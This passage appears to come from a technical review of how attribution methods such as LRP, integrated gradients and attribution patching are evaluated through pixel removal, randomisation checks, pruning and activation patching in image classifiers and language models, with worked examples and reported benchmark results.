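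Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed retraining as the solution in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every image with an uninformative average value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy should come from lost information rather than from the images being unfamiliar. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation, IG and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than removing random pixels, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. They did not test LRP.

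This is the best result for averaged gradients in any of these tests, but Arras and colleagues object that it concerns a different network from the one that produced the scores. In the two-pixel example, if ROAR removes x₁ from all the training data, the new network can learn to use x₂ and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then count x₁ as unimportant, although the original network gave it a larger weight than x₂. The test is better suited to finding which pixels contain information about the class than to finding which pixels a particular network used.

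Retraining can also let the new network learn from the shape of the removed region. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a dog, the network can learn to recognise the dog from the outline of the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem and proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the hole harder to see by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The original network then classifies the repaired image, so ROAD needs no retraining and takes much less computation than ROAR. With ROAD, the ranking of methods also depended less on whether the test removed the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first.

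In the two-pixel example, filling in x₁ from its neighbour restores it to 1 and leaves the output unchanged, while setting it to zero changes the output by 10. Both results are correct. The first measures how much the output depends on information that only x₁ supplies, and the second measures how the network responds to a value of x₁ that contradicts x₂. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains what replaced the removed features.

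### Randomising the network

Another test changes the network instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation maps stayed much the same even after the higher layers were randomized. In a second version of the test, they compared the maps of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

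Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) applied a similar idea to LRP in *When Explanations Lie*. They found that the maps from many modified backward passes, including the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, hardly depended on the weights of the later layers. DeepLIFT was an exception. They also fed random relevance into a high layer and measured whether different starting values produced the same pattern in lower layers.

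The cause is that this rule passes on only positive shares. Take a network with two units in each layer, where each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. The table starts with all the relevance on one unit or the other:

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
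| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

Each layer mixes the relevance, which shrinks the difference between the two cases to a fifth of its previous size. After a few layers, the scores are almost the same wherever the relevance started. If the two starting points represented two classes, their maps would be nearly identical. Real networks have many more units, and their shares vary between layers, but repeated mixing by positive shares tends to have the same effect.

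Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passes 200% to the unit below and −100% to the other, the two starting points give (2, −1) and (−1, 2) after one layer and (5, −4) and (−4, 5) after two. The difference between them triples at every layer. This preserves information about the later layers, but it also amplifies small changes, producing the noise that LRP's other rules were meant to remove. The 0-rule keeps its negative shares, so the criticism applies only to some LRP rules, including some of those that produce the cleanest maps.

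Binder, one of LRP's original developers, and colleagues replied in 2023 in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They showed that uninformative, noisy maps easily score well on randomisation tests, because two noisy maps differ greatly from each other. They also argued that a good map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised, because the activations below those layers don't change. A filter with an activation of 100 will probably still contribute far more to the output than one with an activation of 1, even when the weights above them are random. They concluded that these tests should not be used to rank attribution methods, especially since the rankings disagreed with those from perturbation tests.

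In a related defence, Arras and colleagues had said it was unsurprising that maps for different classes look alike, because an ordinary image classifier detects all the important features in a picture and combines them into class scores only near the end. They therefore preferred a task where the question specifies which object the network should examine.

These replies are good reasons not to treat a large change after randomisation as proof that a map is right, or a moderate change as proof that it is wrong. But they don't justify a rule whose maps stay nearly the same whatever relevance enters at the top. Those maps may show which parts of an image the lower layers respond to, and may do well on a perturbation test if the image contains a single object, but they can't explain why the network chose one class over another. Users can check for this problem without randomisation by computing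 maps for two competing classes and seeing whether they differ.

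## Testing by pruning which method finds the neurons and filters that matter

Pruning can test a ranking of hidden units by removing the lowest-scoring units first and measuring the network's accuracy after each cut, until accuracy collapses. The more units that can be removed before then, the better the ranking identified units the network doesn't need.

Many pruning studies retrain the network after every cut to produce a small network that works well, but pruning without retraining is a better test of the ranking. With retraining, if a poor ranking removes a filter the network relied on, the remaining filters can learn to replace it, and the final accuracy barely reflects the mistake. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason different rankings led to similar results in its tests with retraining.

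### The scores

The table shows five pruning scores for the hidden neurons of f = 2·h₁ + h₂ at (2, 1), where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1 and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3. Here w is the vector of a neuron's incoming weights, and ‖w‖ is its ℓ2 norm.

| Score | Formula | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | ‖w‖ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gradient | \|∂f/∂h\| | 2 | 1 |
| First-order Taylor | \|h·∂f/∂h\| | 2 | 3 |
| SInGE | ‖w‖ · average of ‖∂f/∂w‖ as w shrinks to zero | 6.3 | 3.2 |
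| LRP | R | 2 | 3 |
| Drop in f when the neuron is removed | | 2 | 3 |

Scoring by weight size requires no data. The Taylor score is activation × gradient, and Molchanov and colleagues use the gradient of the training loss instead of the output. A filter's LRP score is the relevance summed over all positions in its feature map and averaged over a set of reference images.

SInGE adapts integrated gradients (IG) to pruning. Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, shrink a neuron's weights in steps, multiplying them by a factor μ such as 0.95 each time, and add up

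Σₛ ‖μˢ·w‖ · ‖∇f(μˢ·w)‖,

where ∇f(μˢ·w) is the gradient with respect to the weights after s steps. (The table multiplies the sum by 1 − μ, which turns it into an average along the path.) They wanted to catch neurons whose gradient is small at first but grows as the weights shrink, and they observed several of these in a trained network. But SInGE multiplies the sizes of two vectors and ignores their directions, so it gives an upper limit on the change in output, not an estimate of it. In the example it would remove h₂ first, although losing h₂ costs more.

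Yvinec and colleagues compared these scores on ResNet-56, an image classifier with an accuracy of 93.46% on CIFAR-10. They report the following accuracies without retraining:

| Score | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 42.35% | 19.13% |
| Gradient | 77.68% | 28.31% |
| Weight size × gradient | 92.36% | 90.28% |
| SInGE | 93.23% | 92.80% |

Most of the improvement comes from multiplying the gradient by the weight size. Averaging along the path adds only 2.5 percentage points at 85% pruning. The gap looks far larger at 90% pruning, where SInGE kept 85.38% accuracy and the score without averaging fell to 10%, which is chance level. But the paper also lists 85.38% as a result after 1,000 steps of retraining, so the 90% comparison may have involved retraining. Yvinec and colleagues did not test LRP.

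### LRP against gradients in image classifiers

Yeom and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, tested the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. They started each backward pass with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit, so that every reference image counted equally. Their networks were AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet and then adapted to five smaller datasets. In the tests with retraining, they removed 5% of the filters at a time and retrained after each cut. These are some of the accuracies:

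| Network and dataset | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weight size | Gradient | Taylor | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 55% | 88.6% | 82.1% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| VGG-16, flowers | 70% | 82.3% | 71.8% | 70.5% | 72.1% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 55% | 88.3% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50, flowers | 70% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 76.8% |

Pruning by LRP gave the highest accuracy in 16 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset. Pruning by weight size was best in the other four, each time by less than 0.2 points. The 18-point gap between LRP and Taylor on ResNet-50 shows that retraining doesn't always hide a difference between rankings.

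The comparison somewhat favors LRP, because removing the same number of filters does not reduce computation equally. On VGG-16 with the flowers dataset, the network pruned with LRP still needed 4.5 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, against 2.4 billion for the one pruned with Taylor. LRP had removed more filters near the output, where each filter requires less computation. LRP's lead could be smaller if the pruned networks required equal computation.

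Without rescaling in each layer, pruning by weight, gradient or Taylor scores sometimes removed so much of one layer that the input was disconnected from the output. LRP needs no rescaling because conservation already gives each layer the same total relevance. Some of its advantage may therefore come from how it divides the cuts between layers rather than from ranking the filters better within each layer.

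For the tests without retraining, Yeom and colleagues first used small networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, trained to separate groups of points in a plane. They removed the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons in one go. On a dataset of two interlocking crescents, where the intact network was 99.9% accurate, the results depended on the number of reference points per class:

| Score | 1 point | 5 points | 100 points |
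|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Gradient | 83.1% | 86.1% | 93.5% |
| Taylor | 79.8% | 84.7% | 94.8% |
| LRP | 85.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With one reference point per class, pruning by weight size clearly worked best, probably because a neuron that happens to be off for those few points gets a Taylor or LRP score of zero, even if it matters for other inputs. LRP overcame this problem with five points per class, while the gradient scores still lagged behind with 100.

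Yeom and colleagues then pruned the large image networks for tasks with only three randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using ten reference images per class and repeating each test 20 times. LRP's largest lead over Taylor at any pruning rate was 9.6 points on VGG-16, 61.8 on ResNet-18 and 51.8 on ResNet-50. Its largest leads over weight size were 27.1, 48.3 and 30.2. Typical gaps were smaller, but these results are still strong evidence for LRP when data are scarce and retraining is impossible. In a related test with cats and dogs, LRP kept accuracy close to 100% through most of the pruning. In two of the 20 runs on VGG-16, however, accuracy dropped suddenly after about half the filters were gone and then recovered, which they could not explain.

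### Tuning LRP for pruning

Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, searched for the LRP rules that work best for pruning. They divided each network into four groups of layers and tried different rules in each group. For the vision transformer, they also varied the rule for the softmax. They tried ranking units by the absolute value of their relevance as well as by the signed value. They again tested on three ImageNet classes, with ten reference images per class and no retraining.

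The table shows the average accuracy over 20 pruning rates from 0% to 95%:

| Network and units removed | Tuned LRP | LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | IG | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18, filters | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Vision transformer, neurons | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer, attention heads | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

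On attention heads, both IG and the rule from the 2019 study did slightly worse than removing heads at random.

The search scored each setting by accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, the same measure used to report the results. IG was the only gradient method compared, and Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues did not tune it, reasoning that its only setting is the number of steps. But IG also needs a reference and, for hidden units, a choice between several formulas. The comparison therefore can't show how well a tuned gradient method would have done.

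The tuning may not explain much of LRP's lead, though. For attention heads, using the ε-rule in every layer scored 0.85, the same as the tuned version. For neurons, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.87 for the tuned version. In the convolutional networks, the settings found by the search used the ε-rule almost everywhere, with ε set to one millionth, and ranked units by the size of their relevance.

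With such a tiny ε, the best LRP setting for convolutional networks was close to activation × gradient, a gradient method that the study did not include under that name. The ε-rule produces noisy maps at the input, but Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layers have less noise and that summing the scores across a filter's positions reduces it further.

It also makes the 2019 result harder to interpret. The Taylor score is activation × gradient too, yet it performed much worse than an LRP rule that the later study found inferior. This may be because Taylor uses the gradient of the training loss, which shrinks for confident predictions much as the gradient of a probability does. A few uncertain images could then dominate an average over ten. Rescaling in each layer could also matter. Testing activation × gradient on the logit, with and without rescaling, would help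 settle this.

The LRP rules that worked best for pruning hidden units were not the best for explaining inputs. A set of rules that had worked well for heat maps of the vision transformer's input scored only 0.75 for pruning neurons and 0.78 for attention heads. The rules tuned for pruning gave noisier and less faithful heat maps. A method's success in a pixel-removal test is therefore weak evidence that it will rank a network's internal parts well.

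### Language models

Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, applied LRP to individual weights. They gave each weight the relevance that flows through it under the ε-rule, averaged over 128 passages of text, and removed the lowest-scoring half of each row in the weight matrices. They compared LRP with weight size and with Wanda, which multiplies the size of a weight by the norm of the activations it receives. This comparison had no gradient baseline. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

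| Method | TinyLlama | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.98 | 5.48 | 6.13 |
| Weight size | 24.42 | 16.13 | 206.82 |
| Wanda | 11.52 | 6.94 | 9.86 |
| LRP | 11.85 | 7.14 | 9.82 |

Wanda was slightly ahead on two of the three models, and its average accuracy on seven language tasks was higher on all three. It needs no backward pass, and its scores do not depend on the model's output. General compression is therefore a poor test of attribution, since a method can do well without measuring contribution to any particular output. LRP improved to 11.35 on TinyLlama with 8,192 passages, but Wanda's software ran out of memory above 1,024, so there is no comparison at that size.

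The same study did include a gradient baseline in its experiments on OPT-125M, a small language model. In one experiment, the researchers pruned the model and checked whether it could still complete sentences like the earlier example about Mary and John. Pruning with LRP preserved this ability with fewer weights than pruning with the gradient. When the researchers removed whole attention heads, every method did poorly.

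Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues also looked for neurons behind toxic text. They took each neuron's relevance on ordinary text, subtracted its relevance on 93 prompts that had produced highly toxic replies, and removed the neurons with the lowest results. Removing 100 neurons chosen by LRP, about 0.3% of the total, made the replies less toxic on average without worsening perplexity on ordinary text. Choosing neurons by the gradient or Wanda was less effective. But the results for individual prompts come from the same 93 prompts used to choose the neurons, so they do not show how well the change works on new prompts.

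In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used LRP to look for neurons that Llama-2-7B needs for a particular language. They compared LRP with selecting neurons by how often they activate and with selecting them at random, but not with any gradient method. Setting the neurons that LRP selected for Vietnamese to zero lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37% to 22%, roughly the level of guessing among four answers. English accuracy also fell, from 46% to 35%, and Chinese from 35% to 28%.

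Their summary score is higher when the target language suffers more than the others:

| Target language | LRP-based choice | Activation-based choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Vietnamese | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Le and Li's method did worse than random choice for Chinese, although they state that it beat both alternatives in every setting. Removing the neurons selected as Chinese hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese.

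CRANE is also only an indirect test of LRP. It selects neurons by the kurtosis of their relevance scores, which is high when a few examples have extreme values. Multiplying all of a neuron's scores by 0.001 leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so a neuron that contributes almost nothing can still be selected. The failure on Chinese could come from this selection step rather than from the relevance scores.

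### Redundant units and the top of the ranking

If a network stays accurate after pruning, it can do without the removed units, but those units may still have contributed to its predictions. In the small networks of Yeom and colleagues, pruning by weight size and pruning by LRP each removed 1,000 of 3,000 neurons. Two random sets of that size would share about 33% of their neurons. The overlap on the three datasets was 38%, 42% and 25%, little more than chance. Yet both methods largely preserved accuracy, even though each removed many neurons that the other kept. These networks had been trained with dropout, which encourages this kind of redundancy.

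Scores for single units miss such backups, as they do with max(x₁, x₂). Molchanov and colleagues assume that units are independent when they derive the Taylor score. To limit the error this causes, they remove one feature map at a time and recompute the scores after each removal, so a backup's score can rise once its partner is removed. A single ranking made before any pruning would miss that rise.

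Pruning is also a weak test of whether a method identifies the units that matter most. When the lowest-ranked third of units is removed, the accuracy is the same however the method ordered the rest. That order affects the result only at higher pruning rates, when the network may already be badly damaged.

The two ends of a ranking can differ greatly in reliability. Yeom and colleagues recomputed the scores with different sets of ten reference points per class and checked how many neurons stayed in the lowest 250 and the highest 250:

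| Score | Overlap among the lowest 250 | Overlap among the highest 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83–92% | 64–76% |
| Taylor | 83–92% | 46–51% |
| LRP | 79–95% | 93–94% |

All three scores gave fairly consistent results for which neurons to discard, but only LRP gave consistent results for which ones mattered most. A consistent ranking can still be wrong, so checking the top of it requires intervening on the highest-scoring units, as the toxicity experiment did.

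## Testing by patching which method finds the language-model components that matter

Activation patching replaces one activation in a language model with the value it takes on another prompt, and measures how much the output changes. Gradient methods can estimate this change with far less computation, and researchers can test them by comparing their estimates with the measured effects of real patches. Researchers also test whole rankings by keeping the highest-scoring components, patching all the others and checking whether the model still gives its usual answer. LRP-based scores usually predict the effects of single patches better than plain gradients do, but they don't always pick a better set of components to keep.

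### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains the method with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the language model GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". A second prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right continuation. The original is called the clean prompt, and the altered version is called the corrupted prompt. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the model has to name the person who receives the bag.

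The output to explain is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Suppose this difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. To patch a component, we run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations. We then run it on the corrupted prompt, replace that component's activation with the stored value, and compute the rest of the network from there. If the logit difference rises from −3 to 2, the patch has recovered five of the six points separating the corrupted run from the clean one.

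Both prompts are English sentences that need a name next, so components that detect either of these features have similar activations in both runs, and patching them changes little. The experiment therefore isolates the part of the computation that depends on which name appears twice, and can't show how the model determines that a name should come next.

Results from a single pair of prompts can also be misleading. In GPT-2 Small, a fixed bias raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the total difference. Nanda cancels this bias by swapping the roles of the two prompts and averaging the results.

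Each position in the text has a residual stream, a list of numbers to which every layer adds its output, and a patch can replace the whole list. Attention layers, which contain the heads, alternate with MLP layers, which contain the neurons. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, patching the residual stream at the changed name restores the answer "Mary", but in the late layers only patching it at the final word does. The change happens around layers 7 and 8, where certain heads carry the information from the changed name to the final word.

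The result also depends on the direction of patching. Putting clean values into the corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted values into the clean run shows which are necessary for it. In the earlier example f = max(x₁, x₂), restoring just one input to 1 at (0, 0) raises f to 1, but corrupting just one input to 0 at (1, 1) changes nothing. With min(x₁, x₂), restoring one input changes nothing, but corrupting one lowers the output to 0.

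A patch that recovers 50% may only have destroyed the model's information about both names, since setting both logits to zero would also move the difference between them from −3 to 0.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient. If L is the logit difference and a component's activation is a list of numbers aᵢ, the estimate is

Σᵢ (aᵢ(clean) − aᵢ(corrupted)) · ∂L/∂aᵢ,

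with the derivatives taken on the corrupted prompt. This is gradient × input with the distance to another prompt's activation in place of the distance to zero.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each component, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, counting the backward pass as two, which is about 30,000 times less.

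Nanda compared the estimates with real patches in GPT-2 Small. The two agreed well for the outputs of individual heads, the attention weights, and the queries and keys, which are the vectors a head multiplies together to get its attention scores. They also agreed for most whole layers, but the estimates were poor for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer.

Attribution patching uses a straight-line estimate, which works best for small changes, but replacing the whole residual stream at one position is a large change. Normalisation adds to the error. Suppose the stream has two numbers, (1, 7) on the corrupted prompt and (7, 1) on the clean one. The next step divides both numbers by their root mean square, which is 5, and L is the first result minus the second. The patch raises L from −1.2 to 1.2, a change of 2.4. The gradient at (1, 7) is (0.224, −0.032), so attribution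 patching gives an estimated change of 1.54.

The linear approximation probably fails at the first MLP layer for a different reason. In GPT-2 Small, this layer acts largely as an extension of the token embedding. Changing "John" to "Mary" jumps between two of about 50,000 separate values, and training does little to make the network behave linearly between them.

Another kind of error can be useful. Some heads in GPT-2 Small take over an earlier head's job when that head stops working. Actually patching the earlier head may then change the output very little, but the slope at the starting point can still be steep. Attribution patching would therefore mark the earlier head as important, which wrongly predicts the patch's effect but draws attention to a redundant head that single patches would miss.

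Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, then testing the highest-scoring components with real patches. This rules out false positives with only a few extra forward passes. False negatives are more serious, because nobody tests the components ranked near the bottom.

### The AtP* corrections

AtP*, the improved version by Kramár and colleagues, targets two causes of false negatives. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and patching its query moves the first position's attention score from 8 below the second's to 8 above it. The weight on the first position rises from 0.0003 to 0.9997. The softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient there gives an estimated rise of only 0.005. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly from the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the steps after that.

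The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the estimated direct effect is 1.00 and the estimated effect through later layers is −0.99, the total is 0.01 and the component looks unimportant. But if the true effect through later layers is −0.50, patching the component changes the output by 0.50. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the −0.99 leaves an estimate of 1.00, so the component gets a high score.

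### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the derivative with LRP's propagation coefficient ρ, a unit's relevance divided by its activation:

Σᵢ (aᵢ(patch) − aᵢ(original)) · ρᵢ.

It also takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts built from three sentence templates. In each pair, the second prompt swapped the two people's roles. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs in eight models, and calculated the correlation between the real effects and the estimates from attribution patching (AtP) and RelP:

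| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
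| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The gap was largest for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching scored 0.006 and RelP scored 0.956. It was much smaller on Gemma2-2B, where attribution patching reached 0.910. Both methods did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it is unclear how well RelP works at the scale of current models.

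In this experiment, RelP used LRP's 0-rule for linear layers, which by itself gives the same scores as gradient × input, and no special rule for attention. In GPT-2 and Pythia, it differed from attribution patching only in treating the normalisation divisor and part of the activation function as constants. Qwen2 and Gemma2 also needed the half-rule for their gates. The whole improvement therefore came from these changes, though the experiment didn't measure how much each one helped.

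The two-number example shows how a frozen divisor can help. It also shows when the ordinary gradient is better. Each row replaces (1, 7) with a different value:

| New value | Actual change in L | Gradient estimate | Estimate with frozen divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | 2.40 | 1.54 | 2.40 |
| (14, 2) | 2.40 | 3.07 | 3.60 |
| (1.1, 7) | 0.0225 | 0.0224 | 0.0200 |

Freezing the divisor gives the exact answer for (7, 1) because both values have the same root mean square, so the divisor doesn't change. Two prompts that differ in one word may well produce residual streams of similar size, which would explain the gain on such prompts. For (14, 2), the divisor doubles, and freezing it makes the estimate worse. For a very small change, the ordinary gradient is almost exact. That fits attribution patching's good results on attention outputs in most of the smaller models, but it can't explain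 why the method did so badly on them in GPT-2 Large.

A high correlation also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, because the largest effects dominate it. If four components have real effects of 10, 1, 0.5 and 0, and a method estimates 10, 0, 0.5 and 1, the correlation is 0.985 even though the method ranks the last three in reverse order.

### Circuits of neurons

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that can produce a behaviour by itself. To test one, researchers keep its components, replace all the others with their average activations, and calculate

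faithfulness = (L(circuit) − L(nothing)) / (L(model) − L(nothing)),

where L(nothing) is the result with every component replaced. If L is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with everything replaced and 3.3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. Completeness uses the same formula but keeps everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the job.

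Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for subject–verb agreement, as in "The parents are" against "The parent is". The model has about 459,000 neurons, and they counted the same neuron at different positions in the sentence separately. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. With RelP's ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Ten-step integrated gradients (IG) needed more neurons for the same result.

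The definition of a neuron greatly affects the size of the circuits found. Earlier studies often scored the outputs that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead scored the activations inside the layer, before its final multiplication by a weight matrix, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. Each internal activation goes through its own non-linear function, which encourages individual neurons to specialise, while each output is a mixture of all the internal activations.

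That probably explains part of the contrast with Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of a similar behaviour in the far smaller Pythia-70M. They explained most of the behaviour with about 100 features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. On those features, RelP was about as faithful as ten-step IG overall. RelP did better than IG on neurons. It also did better on features when the circuits left out the autoencoders' error terms for attention and MLP layers, which are the parts of the activations that the features don't reproduce.

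The two studies also used different versions of RelP. Arora and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues let the ordinary gradient pass through them. A result for "RelP" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper lists the propagation rules it used.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons for this example. The researchers sorted 23 of these, all with meaningful descriptions, into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant and looked at the new answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. Scaling changed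 the answer for five of the six groups, but the researchers chose each group's constant from a range of −4 to 4, which makes a change easier to find.

### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests component rankings on 12 combinations of task and model. The tasks are IOI, addition, subtraction, and three sets of multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. MIB keeps the top-ranked share of components, replaces the activations of the rest with those from the paired prompt, and measures the faithfulness of the logit difference. It repeats this for ten shares between 0.1% and 100%. The main score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share kept.

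A random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness stays near 0 until half the components are in place and then rises to 1. Scores can exceed 1, because leaving out components that reduce the logit difference makes it larger than in the full model. If three components contribute 5, 1 and −2, the full model's difference is 4, but keeping only the first two gives a difference of 6 and a faithfulness of 1.5.

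Arora and colleagues state that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB. Later results in *Matryoshka attribution*, which has the same first author, contradict this. The study ranked attention heads and whole MLP layers, and added a measure called compactness. This records how often the right answer still has a higher logit than the alternative, on a scale where going from 0.1% to 1% of the components counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. These are the averages on the validation data, where higher is better for both measures:

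| Method | Faithfulness area | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, attention weights frozen | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP, no attention rule | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| IG, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Real patches, corrupted into clean | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Real patches, clean into corrupted | 0.28 | 0.06 |
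| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Both versions of RelP beat attribution patching but did much worse than AttnLRP, although they use the same rules as AttnLRP outside attention. The RelP version without an attention rule also sends relevance along the same routes as AttnLRP. The difference is that AttnLRP applies the half-rule to the two multiplications in each attention head (queries by keys, and attention weights by values). Adding the half-rule raised the average from 0.85 to 1.32, which suggests that double counting in attention had distorted the ranking.

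GIM scored almost the same as AttnLRP. It also applies the half-rule in attention, but computes the softmax gradient as if the temperature were 2 instead of 1. In the saturated example, this raises the softmax step's estimate from 0.005 to 0.14, which is still far below the weight's actual rise of almost 1. GIM also keeps the ordinary gradient for activation functions, so the comparison with AttnLRP doesn't isolate the effect of the temperature. At best, the results show that softening the softmax gave no clear advantage over AttnLRP's treatment of it.

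IG matched both methods on faithfulness and scored slightly better on compactness, but it needed ten backward passes per example. It did far worse with five steps, so a benchmark that uses only five can underestimate it. At five steps, two versions of IG for hidden units, conductance and IG-inputs, scored almost the same (0.83 and 0.82).

The table in *Matryoshka attribution* lists AtP and AtP* separately. Their faithfulness areas never differed by more than 0.03 on the eight combinations where both were run, so the AtP* corrections brought no clear benefit for heads and whole layers. This is weak evidence about queries, keys and neurons. AtP also scores much higher than attribution patching, for instance 0.77 against 0.25 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, even though the study describes the two methods as the same. This gap may be due to how signs are treated. Averaging absolute values, as Kramár and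 colleagues do, keeps an essential component near the top even when the gradient gives it the wrong sign.

### Why whole MLP layers cause the disagreement

The poorly performing gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the best ones did, but ranked MLP layers differently. This matches Nanda's finding that attribution patching works for head outputs but fails for the first MLP layer.

Misranking a few MLP layers can ruin a method's faithfulness score. At this level GPT-2 Small has only 157 components (144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the input). If the network can't work without a particular MLP layer and a method ranks it in the bottom half, every circuit with up to half the components will fail. The score will then be about 0.25, the same as for a random ranking, even if the method ranks the other 156 components perfectly. Attribution patching scored exactly 0.25 on IOI in three of the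 four models.

This may also explain how RelP can correlate so well with activation patching and still do badly on MIB. One serious mistake among many good estimates barely lowers a correlation, but it can break every small circuit. Without an attention rule, RelP scored 1.41 on IOI in GPT-2 Small but 0.25 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the closely related Qwen2-0.5B, its correlations with activation patching were between 0.92 and 0.98.

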